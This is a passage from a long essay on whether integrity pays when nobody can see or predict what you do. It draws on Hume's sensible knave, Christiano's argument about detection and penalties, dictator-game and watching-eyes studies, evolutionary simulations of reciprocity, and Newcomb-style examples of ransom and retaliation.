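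David Hume's "sensible knave", from the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is more modest than Gyges or the Foole. He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, and he cheats only when it would profit him without noticeably damaging the trust that society needs. Hume admits that it would be hard to give a convincing answer to someone tempted by this reasoning. He replies that honest people have an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that even a knave who is never caught loses his good opinion of himself in exchange for trinkets. He adds that knaves who intend to cheat moderately and in secret tend to give in to a larger temptation, and then lose everyone's trust for good.

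The last of these replies is about detection. Suppose each act of cheating gains the knave 3, but carries a 2% chance of a slip that loses him 200 in future trust. His average loss from slips is 4 per act, more than the 3 he gains, so he has misjudged his own interests. The other replies concern what a person values, and they hold even if nobody could foresee or discover the act. Hume never argues that other people would have predicted the knavery, so his answer doesn't depend on prediction. He does think that other people help to form a person's values, because constantly considering how we look to them keeps our sense of right and wrong alive.

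### Whether a stronger reaction makes up for a lower risk

One might expect the case for behaving well to weaken steadily as the risk of discovery falls. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano argues that it stays about the same until the risk is very close to zero. He imagines that Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing when Bob behaves badly, and he expects her to react about ten times as strongly in the second case. If the penalty is 10 when she has a 50% chance and 100 when she has a 5% chance, the expected costs to Bob are

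0.5 × 10 = 5

0.05 × 100 = 5

So if Bob would gain 3 by behaving badly, he has the same reason not to in both cases.

Christiano gives three reasons to expect the stronger reaction. If Alice wants to discourage bad behaviour and catches a tenth as much of it, she has to punish it ten times as hard, although he grants that she may hold back if harsh punishment burdens her disproportionately. She also has a tenth as much evidence about how people behave in such situations, so each case she hears about should influence her nearly ten times as much. Finally, he thinks people treat cheating as a more serious sign of someone's real character when the cheat probably expected to get away with it.

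The point about evidence works if Alice keeps separate records for acts that are easy to notice and acts that aren't. Suppose people face 200 temptations of each kind, and she learns what happened in 100 of the easily noticed cases and 10 of the others. Each known case then makes up 1/100 of the first record or 1/10 of the second. Multiplying that share by the chance that she learns of the case gives an average influence of 0.005 for both kinds. But if she combines all 110 cases in one record, the tenfold difference returns, because an act then has an average influence of about 0.0045 when it is easy to notice and 0.00045 when it isn't.

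The expected loss also stays constant only while the penalty can keep growing. The worst your friend can do may be to stop confiding in you. If she would otherwise have told you four more secrets worth 10 each, the penalty can't exceed 40.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed for an expected cost of 5 | Expected cost if the penalty can't exceed 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 12.5% | 40 | 5 |
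| 5% | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.4 |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough | 0 |

At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss falls to 2, which is less than the 3 you gain by talking. With this limit, the threat of losing your friend's confidence no longer outweighs that gain once the chance of discovery drops below 3/40, or 7.5%. Christiano is right that the case for integrity can hold steady and then weaken quickly, but it may start to weaken well before the chance of discovery gets close to zero. At zero, even an unlimited penalty makes no difference. He accepts that this extreme case is special, and argues that we shouldn't draw conclusions from it about cases that are merely close to it.

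The argument also requires observers to know how rarely people get caught. If Alice thinks she notices half of all bad behaviour but notices only 5%, she will set the penalty at 10, and Bob's expected penalty will be 0.5. Bob can also do what Hume's knave does and wait for occasions when he is unlikely to be noticed. If Alice correctly believes that she notices 5% of such acts and sets the penalty at 100, but Bob acts only when he can see that the risk is 0.5%, his expected penalty is again 0.5.

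How much an act reveals about character depends on how unusual it is. Suppose Alice thinks, as Glaucon might tell her, that 90% of people would cheat if they were almost certain to get away with it. If she catches Bob cheating in that situation, her estimate that he is such a person rises from 90% to 100%, which hardly changes how she should treat him. If she thinks that only 10% of people would cheat, the same discovery raises her estimate from 10% to 100%. So Christiano's point about character requires most people to be better than Glaucon claims.

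Christiano's best point may be that perfect secrecy is rare. Others' opinions have no bearing on your choice only if your act is unobservable, you give nothing away beforehand, and nobody knows anything about how you decide. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of finding out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance is lower if they would all hear it from the same person, but anyone who is certain they won't be caught has probably overlooked a way it could happen.

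A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the act causes the penalty. So the argument rescues concern for reputation at low risks of discovery, and does nothing for the prediction-based justification itself. The two do add up, however. Let *d* be the chance that your friend finds out and *P* the penalty if she does. Someone who keeps secrets averages 10h, as before, and someone who talks now averages (13 − dP) × f. Keeping secrets is the better policy when

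h/f > 1.3 − dP/10

An expected penalty of 2 lowers the required ratio from 1.3 to 1.1, and if the expected penalty is above 3, your friend doesn't need to tell keepers from talkers at all. In the earlier experiments, strangers who trusted 70% of defectors had a hit rate of about 0.84. That ratio of 1.2 was too low, but an expected penalty of a little over 1 would bring the required ratio below it.

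### Reasons to behave the same way regardless

Christiano also gives reasons for acting with integrity without first working out whether anyone will know, and only some of them depend on prediction. For example, people who can rely on each other can make more deals that benefit both sides, particularly if they don't have to spell out every commitment. This reason depends on prediction, since nobody will enter a deal because of your integrity unless they expect you to have it, so it gives you no reason to return the wallet.

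A rule without exceptions has two advantages. Other people can recognise and rely on it more easily, which matters because they predict what you will do. It also saves you from looking for exceptions, which is useful even if nobody is predicting you. Suppose cheating is safe on one occasion in 50, and would gain you 3 units on that occasion. Checking whether an occasion is safe then gains you an average of 0.06 units, so it isn't worth doing if the effort outweighs that gain. But this gives you no reason to behave well on an occasion that is so obviously safe that you don't need to check.

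Christiano also says that he cares about the people around him. If the best level of integrity for him were slightly below the best level for everyone, he would gladly choose the higher level, because it would help others at little loss to himself. Like guilt, caring enough about your friend makes keeping her secret the better choice under every theory, whatever she predicted or might find out. Christiano also says that integrity satisfies feelings such as the desire to behave honourably, which is close to Hume's reply to the knave.

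If nobody could foresee or discover what you do, the only reasons left are the effort you save and what you care about. This is a problem for anyone who keeps secrets only because of the prediction-based argument. People tend to trust someone who hates lying more than someone who avoids lying to protect her reputation, and they are right to, because the second person will lie when her reputation is safe. Similarly, if your friend can tell that you keep her secrets only because of the argument, she will prefer to confide in someone who cares about her and has never thought about it.

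### What people do when nobody is watching

The dictator game is a rough laboratory version of Glaucon's test. One player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The two never learn each other's identity, but the experimenter usually knows what each dictator gave.

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (working paper 1991, journal version 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues used a double-blind procedure, which kept the decisions secret from the experimenter as well. Fourteen people in one room each took a sealed envelope, opened it inside a large cardboard box and chose what to leave in it for someone in another room. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only blank slips. Everyone left ten pieces of paper in the envelope, so all the envelopes felt the same.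 A recipient who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether someone had kept the money or there had never been any. A participant acting as monitor, rather than the experimenter, handed out the envelopes and recorded what came back, without names. Over three sessions, 36 dictators had money to divide.

| Amount given | Share of dictators |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 67% |
| $1 | About 17% |
| $2 | About 5% |
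| $3 or more | 11% |

Two of the dictators gave half, and one gave $9. In an ordinary dictator game used for comparison, about 20% gave $4 or more. The researchers concluded that most giving in these games comes from concern about what others will think rather than from a private taste for fairness.

In a 1996 follow-up, summarised in EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, three of the researchers relaxed the secrecy in stages. They first removed the monitor and the envelopes without money, then let the experimenters see each person's decision, and finally had each dictator hand in a form and collect payment from the experimenter. People gave more as the secrecy was relaxed, although most individual steps made no statistically significant difference. Bohnet and Frey, in a comment titled *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*,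 challenged the claim that closer contact increases giving by reminding people of norms of reciprocity. In a 1999 reply with the same title, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith reported that more than 60% of their double-blind dictators kept everything and none gave half.

Glaucon would have predicted that everyone would keep all the money. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) note in *Hardnose the Dictator* that people with complete anonymity still share in about 40% of cases. But according to Buchanan (2017) in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, 97% of dictators kept everything when Cherry and colleagues combined anonymity, high stakes and money the dictators had earned. This doesn't prove Glaucon right, because keeping money you have earned isn't unjust, while the people with his rings steal and kill. The game measures generosity more than honesty. It also can't distinguish between the decision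 theories, since a dictator who gives may care about the stranger, doubt the secrecy is complete, or be following a habit from dealings with people she will meet again.

### Pictures of eyes

If people behave well out of a habit of guarding their reputation, a picture of eyes might be enough to trigger that habit. The behavioural scientists Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson tested this with their students in a series of field experiments. *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (Nettle, 2022) describes the best known of these, in a coffee room where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. They contributed more when a picture of eyes was on display. Many researchers have since looked for the same effect elsewhere, often using the dictator game.

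*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reports two meta-analyses of experiments in which some people saw eyes or similar cues. One covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the other covered whether they gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant difference between people who saw the cues and people who didn't. *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13. Another paper by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined two sets of six experiments on whether the cues affect moral judgements. The effect was not significant in one set and borderline in the other.

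Images of eyes might still influence people under particular conditions, which the meta-analyses of generosity didn't test. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover lists some that researchers have proposed. One study found an effect on men but not women. Another found an effect only when few people were around, and a third only when many were. She is concerned that the conditions change from study to study. *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?* argues that the number of people nearby is the factor most likely to have biased the results.

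Generosity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. Antisocial behaviour is closer to Glaucon's question, since his ring-bearers do wrong. Nettle similarly objects that failures to find the effect in laboratory games don't show that his field experiments were mistaken. He may be right, but he acknowledges that his defence needs support from new field experiments of the same kind.

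Newer studies have mostly found no effect. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, found none outside the laboratory. Otsubo, Masuda and Yamaguchi (2023) registered their analysis plan in advance and asked 1,408 Japanese adults how willing they were to donate blood. A picture of eyes made no difference overall. It seemed to make some people more willing if someone else was in the room and they had just read an essay unrelated to blood donation, but the researchers found this only while exploring the data, and it contradicted their prediction about the essay. The title of a 2025 study, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, reports an effect on giving to charity but not to strangers.

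The most informative recent experiment compared pictures of eyes with real observers. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, had 355 students divide 10 Canadian dollars. Some decided in private, some did so after seeing a picture of eyes, and some knew that everyone would see their decision on a whiteboard, beside the number they were wearing. Students whose decisions were public felt more observed than those who decided in private (3.6 versus 2.7 on a seven-point scale), but they gave no more. The picture of eyes changed neither how observed people felt nor how much they gave. The private decisions were hidden from the experimenter too, so this result casts some doubt on Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that most giving depends on who is watching. Rotella and colleagues had many more participants, but selected people who were consistently fair or consistently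 self-interested in a short questionnaire, so their sample was unusual.

They also found signs that self-interested students gave less than fair-minded ones in private, but not in public. They had this information for only about half of the participants, too few to be confident of the result. If it is correct, a friend who has seen only how people behave in public can't tell which of them would keep a secret. Her hit rate and false rate would be the same, and the talkers would do better if there were no risk of discovery.

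## Choosing in situations nobody has met before

Predictors learn from past cases but often have to predict unfamiliar ones, and the choice in front of you may be unlike any they have seen. For example, a friend who has only seen people in public has to guess how they behave in private.

The prediction-based argument can fail in a new situation because the predictor is no longer accurate. Suppose a friend who has told you about her love life for years now tells you that her company is about to be sold, which a journalist would pay to know. She has never seen how you behave when money is at stake. The argument can also fail because you keep a habit that no longer benefits you. Suppose a drunk stranger on a night train tells you his secrets, as he tells everyone, and you will never see him again. He didn't consider whether you were trustworthy and he can't return the favor, but you may still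 keep quiet because you always do.

These two failures show up in different people's behaviour. A predictor who has lost her accuracy treats keepers and talkers alike in the new kind of case. A chooser with an outdated habit keeps making sacrifices to cooperate when nobody's response depends on it, though he may stop once he has had time to notice.

### When past cases are a poor guide

Suppose your friend confides ordinary secrets to keepers 80% of the time and to talkers 50% of the time. She is just as willing overall to confide a commercial secret, but her impressions are a weaker guide to who will keep it. If the stakes are still 10 for hearing the secret and 3 for passing it on, these are the results.

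| How much of her skill carries over | Hit rate | False rate | Keeper's average | Talker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Two thirds | 0.75 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Half | 0.725 | 0.575 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Keeping secrets stops being the better choice once the gap between her rates falls from 0.30 to about 0.17, so the argument can fail while she still has some skill. New situations often change the stakes too. If the journalist's money makes passing the secret on worth 10 instead of 3, her hit rate has to be twice her false rate for the argument to work, and even her full skill isn't enough for that.

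How much of her skill carries over to a new situation depends on her method. Your record with other secrets is a weak guide if none of them was worth money. Reading your face may not help either, because if you have never thought about selling a secret, you have no intention for her to detect. She may still notice something more general, such as how you feel about betraying people, which could affect your choices in both familiar and new situations. A predictor who simulates you has the least trouble, because she can run the simulation in the new situation. But she has to describe that situation correctly, and if she leaves out the journalist, she will predict your choice in a different situation.

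### Testing a track record

If someone tells you that a predictor has been right 95% of the time, that figure may reflect how most people behave, so you need to know her hit rate and her false rate separately. You also need to know that she recorded her forecasts before people chose and that nobody left out her failures.

A short record proves little, even when it is perfect. A predictor who is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 forecasts in a row right. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, you would need about 300 forecasts without a mistake. These figures apply only to cases like the ones in the record. For a new kind of case, a better guide is how often the predictor was right the first time she met each of the earlier kinds. If she was right in 60% of those first attempts and 95% of the later ones, 60% is the better estimate for the new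 case.

These tests don't show whether her forecasts depend on what people choose, because a predictor who goes by nationality could pass them all. To find out, you need the randomised trial suggested earlier, in which you pay half the participants to decide on one box. Suppose each half has 100 people, and she forecasts one box for 80 of those you paid and 50 of the others. The estimated dependence is 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.43.

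That would be more than enough for Newcomb's stakes, where a gap of 0.001 is sufficient. You would learn much less from a trial that found no difference, because ruling out a gap as small as 0.001 could take about two million people in each half. The trial also has to use the new kind of case. The result may not apply exactly to you, because people you have paid to decide on one box may look different from people who decided for themselves.

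It also matters what you randomise. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks worthwhile because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. Then the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way, and start cutting them off, so journeys take much longer than in the trial and some of the safety benefit disappears.

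The daily trial measured the effect of a careful act while other people's expectations stayed the same. To measure the benefit of being known as careful, you would have to assign each fleet a single driving style, let other drivers get used to the fleets, and then compare them. Similarly, if you chose at random whether to pass on each secret and recorded what happened, you would learn the effect of talking after you've been told a secret, but not what you lose by being a talker before anyone tells you one.

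### Whether you will meet again

A chooser in a new situation also has to guess whether the other person will matter to her later. Suppose cooperating with a stranger costs you 2, and defecting would lose you a partner worth 20 if the two of you turn out to have further dealings. If the chance of meeting again is *p*, cooperating is better when

p × 20 > 2, that is, when p > 10%.

It takes strong evidence to bring the chance of meeting someone again below 10%. Suppose you live in a village where you will meet 90% of the people you deal with again. You meet a man with a foreign accent, which is 20 times as common among people passing through as among people who will be back. The odds that you will meet him again fall from 9:1 to 9:20, which is still a 31% chance. You should cooperate unless the evidence is more than 81 times as likely for someone passing through, which would bring the chance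 below 10%.

Suppose you have 100 encounters in which the chance of meeting again is 15%. If you cooperate every time, you give up 2 per encounter, or 200 in total, whereas defecting every time loses you 15 partners worth 20 each, or 300. Cooperating is the better habit by 100, although in 85 of the encounters you give up 2 and get nothing back. Anyone who watched only those 85 would conclude that you kept making the same mistake. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the familiar example of a traveller who tips in a restaurant abroad that she never plans to visit again.

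The habit becomes a mistake if you can't adjust it when the chance is close to zero. At 1%, you would lose 0.2 on average by defecting, and you would be giving up 2 to avoid that loss.

This reasoning is about repayment rather than prediction. A causal decision theorist accepts it because defecting would cause them to lose the partner. It may still explain why people cooperate when no prediction-based argument applies, so their cooperation is poor evidence that they accept such an argument.

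### A simulation of the habit

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested whether natural selection would produce such a habit. Their computer simulation randomly paired 500 agents in each generation. Some pairs played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. The others had a fixed probability of continuing after each round. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by more.

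The agents didn't know which kind of game they were in. Each saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, but the two ranges overlapped. An agent that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. An agent that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their winnings, with occasional small mutations, for 10,000 generations.

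Delton and colleagues varied four things.

| What they varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Benefit of cooperation to the partner | Ten values from 1.5 to 10 |
| Average length of a repeated game | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds |
| Share of games that were one-shot | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% |
| Distance between the two ranges of cues, in standard deviations | 1, 2 or 3 |

They ran every combination four times, for a total of 3,000 runs of each version of the simulation. In one version, agents judged which kind of game was more likely as accurately as the evidence allowed, and evolution could change how often they cooperated after each judgment. At the start, agents almost always cooperated when they believed a game was repeated, and almost never when they believed it was one-shot. The results below are for a benefit of 3, with half of all games one-shot. The break-even column is a simple calculation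 from the payoffs, assuming that a partner in a repeated game plays tit-for-tat.

| Average length of repeated games | Chance that a "one-shot" belief is wrong | Chance at which cooperating breaks even | How often agents with that belief evolved to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

Over ten rounds, for example, two cooperators gain 2 each per round, or 20 each in total, while an agent that defects against tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting against an agent that would have cooperated therefore loses 17, and cooperating with a defector loses 1, so cooperation breaks even when the chance that the other agent will cooperate is 1/18. In the last row, the agents were only just above that point, which may be why they cooperated about half the time.

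In the other version, agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution could change how much evidence they needed before believing that a game was one-shot. They evolved to need very strong evidence. With the benefit still at 3 and the middle distance between the cues, they cooperated in about 60% of games that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Agents also evolved to cooperate in one-shot games when Delton and colleagues made them defect by accident 5% of the time and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy of never cooperating again after a partner defects.

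Delton and colleagues call this cooperation "irrational" in quotation marks, and the break-even column suggests that it isn't really irrational. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, likewise conclude that the behaviour in such models matches what an unbiased rational agent would do. They also find that this behaviour doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust as they learn more about how long a relationship will last. In new situations, then, someone who can keep learning has less need of a fixed habit.

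Other critics doubt that repeated dealings would have produced cooperation at all. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, points out that the simulated agents could use only two strategies out of infinitely many. Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to two other strategies in combination. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections, can spread because it does better than tit-for-tat against players who defect in the first round and then reciprocate. Those players then exploit its forgiveness and take over. When Zefferman added more strategies, one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. He thinks people inherit a tendency to learn their own society's norms, whether or not those norms are cooperative.

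Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that such complexity isn't needed to explain why you would be decent to a man you meet in an airport. You lose a little by being decent if you never see him again, but much more by treating him badly if you do. This is a good argument for cooperating where most people already reciprocate, but Zefferman was asking how they came to reciprocate.

In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues let players choose how much to give and how to respond to each amount. When players interacted repeatedly, generous strategies often spread at first. But once everyone was generous, small differences in how players would respond to a mean partner hardly affected their winnings, so those responses drifted. This allowed other strategies to spread, first those of players who gave more than a mean partner but less than a generous one, and then those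 of players who steadily gave less. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

Cooperation did evolve when groups also competed with each other, but only towards members of the same group. People in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. If human habits of cooperation have this origin, a stranger in an unfamiliar situation can't count on others to cooperate with him unless he seems to belong to their group.

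### A population of FDT agents

The agents in those simulations try to guess whether a relationship will last, but they don't judge each other's character. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates agents that do. It has 10,000 agents of three types: cooperators, defectors and followers of FDT. Topper uses the defectors to represent CDT, since a causal decision theorist always defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperating players get 7 each, and two defecting players get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

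Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents know this and assume that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. With these payoffs, they cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. If each type makes up a third of the population, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, so FDT spreads.

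FDT agents also took over when they started as a small minority, but only because random mutations kept adding more of them until there were enough to cooperate. Without mutations, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. This is similar to Gauthier's result that conditional cooperation benefits people only when enough of them practise it.

Topper ran a similar contest with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. When the predictor was 99% accurate and the larger prize was ten times the smaller, FDT agents quickly took over, even when the population started with only causal decision theorists. In six further runs with random prizes and predictor accuracies above 50%, FDT agents quickly came to dominate in three. The lowest predictor accuracy in those three was 69%.

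The simulation shows that FDT does well when others can read you, but it assumes that they can. The signal has a fixed accuracy, every FDT agent knows what it is, and nobody meets a situation in which it stops working. Suppose its accuracy fell to 60% while FDT agents went on trusting it. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents would average 6.2 and defectors 6.4, so the FDT agents' share of the population would shrink. Topper's agents avoid this because they know how accurate the signal is and stop cooperating at 60% or below. People in a new situation usually don't know how accurate the signal is.

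The prisoner's dilemma version also leaves out agents who act differently from how they seem. A single agent who sent the same signals as an FDT agent but always defected would average 7.8, more than any of the three types in the simulation. The signal would not expose him, because it identifies an agent's type and not his choice. Topper's agents reject his strategy because they suppose that every other FDT agent would adopt it too, which is a reason to cooperate with a copy rather than to satisfy a predictor.

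### Cooperating on impulse

According to what the psychologist David Rand and colleagues called the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn to cooperate automatically because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. They carry this habit into an unfamiliar one-shot game, unless they stop to think and realise that cooperating won't benefit them there. If so, people might cooperate more when they have no time to think. *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, by Horowitz and Michalaki, describes the hypothesis and the attempts to test it.

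In 2012, Rand and colleagues reported ten studies using games in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pool. The group does best if everyone contributes, but in a single round each player does best by keeping the money. People who decided quickly gave more. To test whether speed was the cause, the researchers told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds, and those under time pressure gave more.

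In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues coordinated a replication of one of these studies by 21 teams. The result depended on whom they counted.

| Extra contribution under time pressure | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whether or not they kept to the time limit | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who kept to it | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

The first row is the better test, because leaving people out can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all people are quick deciders who always give 60% of their money, half are slow deciders who always give 40%, and time pressure affects neither. With everyone included, both conditions average 50%. Excluding everyone who misses the time limit creates a 20-point difference, because only the quick deciders remain under time pressure, averaging 60%, and only the slow deciders remain in the waiting condition,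 averaging 40%.

Two other papers raise further doubts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) questions whether a habit learned in one setting transfers to another without effort, since you first have to recognise that the two are alike. According to its full title, extreme time pressure favours self-regarding choices. The title of a 2021 study, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, also suggests that people's first impulse is not generous. The study contrasts the hypothesis with strong reciprocity, a willingness to make sacrifices to cooperate when you expect others to do the same.

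People may still bring habits into new situations even if hurrying them doesn't reveal it. They can still follow a habit after ten seconds of thought, and thinking for longer may only remind them of more reasons for it.

### Learning that a habit no longer pays

Experience may be a better test than time pressure, because a habit that came from other situations should weaken when it stops being rewarded. The review *Cooperation and Learning in Unfamiliar Situations* concludes that people begin by cooperating or not according to the incentives they are used to, then adjust to the new ones. It argues that people stop helping strangers in the laboratory because they learn that helping brings them neither money nor approval. If they had been helping out of concern for the strangers, that discovery shouldn't have mattered.

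This adjustment can be slow. When Naito and Shirado's program predicted "both boxes" every time, nearly a third of the participants were still giving up the sure dollar in the fifth round. Someone who loses 2 per encounter through a habit, and takes five encounters to drop it, loses 10 in total. That loss is small if the new situation lasts for years, but if it lasts for only five encounters, the person adjusts too late to avoid any of it.

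Learning from experience can also destroy a habit that benefits you. Each time your friend tells you a secret, you can see that passing it on would bring you 3 more, but it is harder to see which secrets she would have kept from you if you were a talker. If you judge each act by what followed it, you will learn to talk, even though people who keep secrets do better overall.

Bell and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial learners that estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent one is worth 5. If *x* is the probability of taking one box, then

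One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

Average for the learner: 5 + 5x

Taking both boxes always pays 5 more than taking one, but the learner's average payoff rises from 5 to 10 as it becomes more likely to take only one. If it keeps trying both acts, it can settle only on taking both boxes, which pays 5. In general, such learners can settle only on acts that are best given the predictions their own behaviour produces, and in some problems they never settle. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work avoids this by having learners compare whole policies instead of single acts.

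In a 2026 experiment, training a language model on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself moved its stated views towards causal decision theory (CDT). Because the other player was a copy and not a predictor, the result is evidence about whether the model thinks it should cooperate with something that reasons as it does. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would honour the trust someone had placed in it.

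## Predictors who threaten, punish or try to outguess you

An extortionist looks for a victim she predicts will pay, much as a friend looks for someone she predicts will keep her secrets. People often defend refusing to pay by saying that nobody threatens a person who never gives in. This argument has the same form as the one for keeping secrets, but it requires a far more accurate predictor.

### Refusing to pay a ransom

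Suppose a criminal gang can encrypt a company's files. The company can pay 100 to get them back, or refuse and lose 10,000. A refusal also hurts the gang, because the gang has wasted its work and attracted the police. So the gang studies companies before it attacks, and prefers those it expects to pay.

Let *p* be the chance that it attacks a company that would pay, and *r* the chance that it attacks one that would refuse. Refusing is the better policy when

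r × 10,000 < p × 100, that is, when r < p/100.

| Chance of an attack on a payer | Chance of an attack on a refuser | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, the gang attacks refusers a fiftieth as often as payers, yet refusing costs twice as much. The gang's two rates would have to differ by a factor of 100, compared with 1.3 for your friend's rates in the secret example. Rates of 0.5 and 0.005 correspond to an odds ratio of 199, while strangers who had talked for up to half an hour achieved an odds ratio of about 2.19. The company would probably gain more from keeping backups. If backups cut the loss from refusing to 200, refusing is better whenever the gang attacks refusers less than half as often as payers.

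Some extortionists don't predict anything. If sending malicious software to one more company costs almost nothing, a gang may send it to everyone and collect from whoever pays. Refusers then suffer as many attacks as payers, so at an attack rate of 0.5 they lose an average of 5,000 and payers lose 50. Even a few gangs like this can make refusing worse than paying. Suppose one gang predicts perfectly and attacks half of all payers and no refusers, while a second attacks any company with probability *x*. Payers lose (0.5 + *x*) × 100 and refusers lose *x* × 10,000, so paying is better once *x* exceeds about 0.5%.

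Once the gang has locked the files, CDT and EDT recommend paying the 100. FDT recommends refusing, provided the gang's choice of victims depended closely enough on how the company decides. The theories disagree in the same way over the secret and in Bomb. Reputation could also give a causal decision theorist a reason to refuse, but at these stakes a refusal would have to save the company more than 99 later ransoms.

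### A letter about termites

Accurate prediction can also make a pointless payment look sensible. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay on reading it, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay.

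If you receive the letter and pay, you can infer that you have no termites and lose only $1,000, whereas if you refuse, you can infer that you have them and lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though payers have termites just as often as refusers do. Here is what happens if 1% of houses have termites.

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
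| 100 owners who would pay | 1 | 99 | $1,099,000 |
| 100 owners who would refuse | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The predictor does track your choice, but your choice affects only whether she writes to you, not whether you have termites. Levinstein and Soares prefer this example to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence, which can rescue EDT in the lesion case, doesn't work here. Anyone relying on a prediction-based justification should therefore check that the forecast affects the thing they care about, as well as that it depends on their choice.

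### Punishing people who wrong you

Following Christiano's rule literally would mean making extreme threats. You could resolve to bomb Moscow if Russia invaded Latvia, and you would never have to follow through, because everyone would know and nobody would invade. Christiano gives this example himself and says he would not do it. He doesn't assume that being arbitrarily vindictive would guarantee that others behave well.

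Real threats sometimes fail, and then you have to carry them out. Let *i* be the chance of an invasion if you would not retaliate, and *j* the chance if you would. If the invasion costs *V* and retaliating costs a further *R*, being someone who retaliates is better when

j × (V + R) < i × V, that is, when i/j > 1 + R/V.

If retaliation would do a hundred times as much harm as the invasion, your willingness to retaliate must make invasions more than 101 times rarer to be justified, but if it would do a tenth as much harm, they need only become 1.1 times rarer. A harsher threat may deter more people, but it has to deter a great many more to justify the harm it does when it fails. For anyone who cares about the people living in Moscow, *R* includes the harm to them.

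Christiano was less restrained about ordinary wrongs. In 2016 he said he was hesitant to take revenge, but that if someone had wronged him because they expected no bad consequences, he was willing to do "malicious things that have no direct good consequences for me." He was keen on revenge only when the wrong was also inefficient for society. When he wrote his comment six years later, he had become mostly unwilling to retaliate like this, except against people who had opted in, for example by agreeing to a contract or putting down a deposit.

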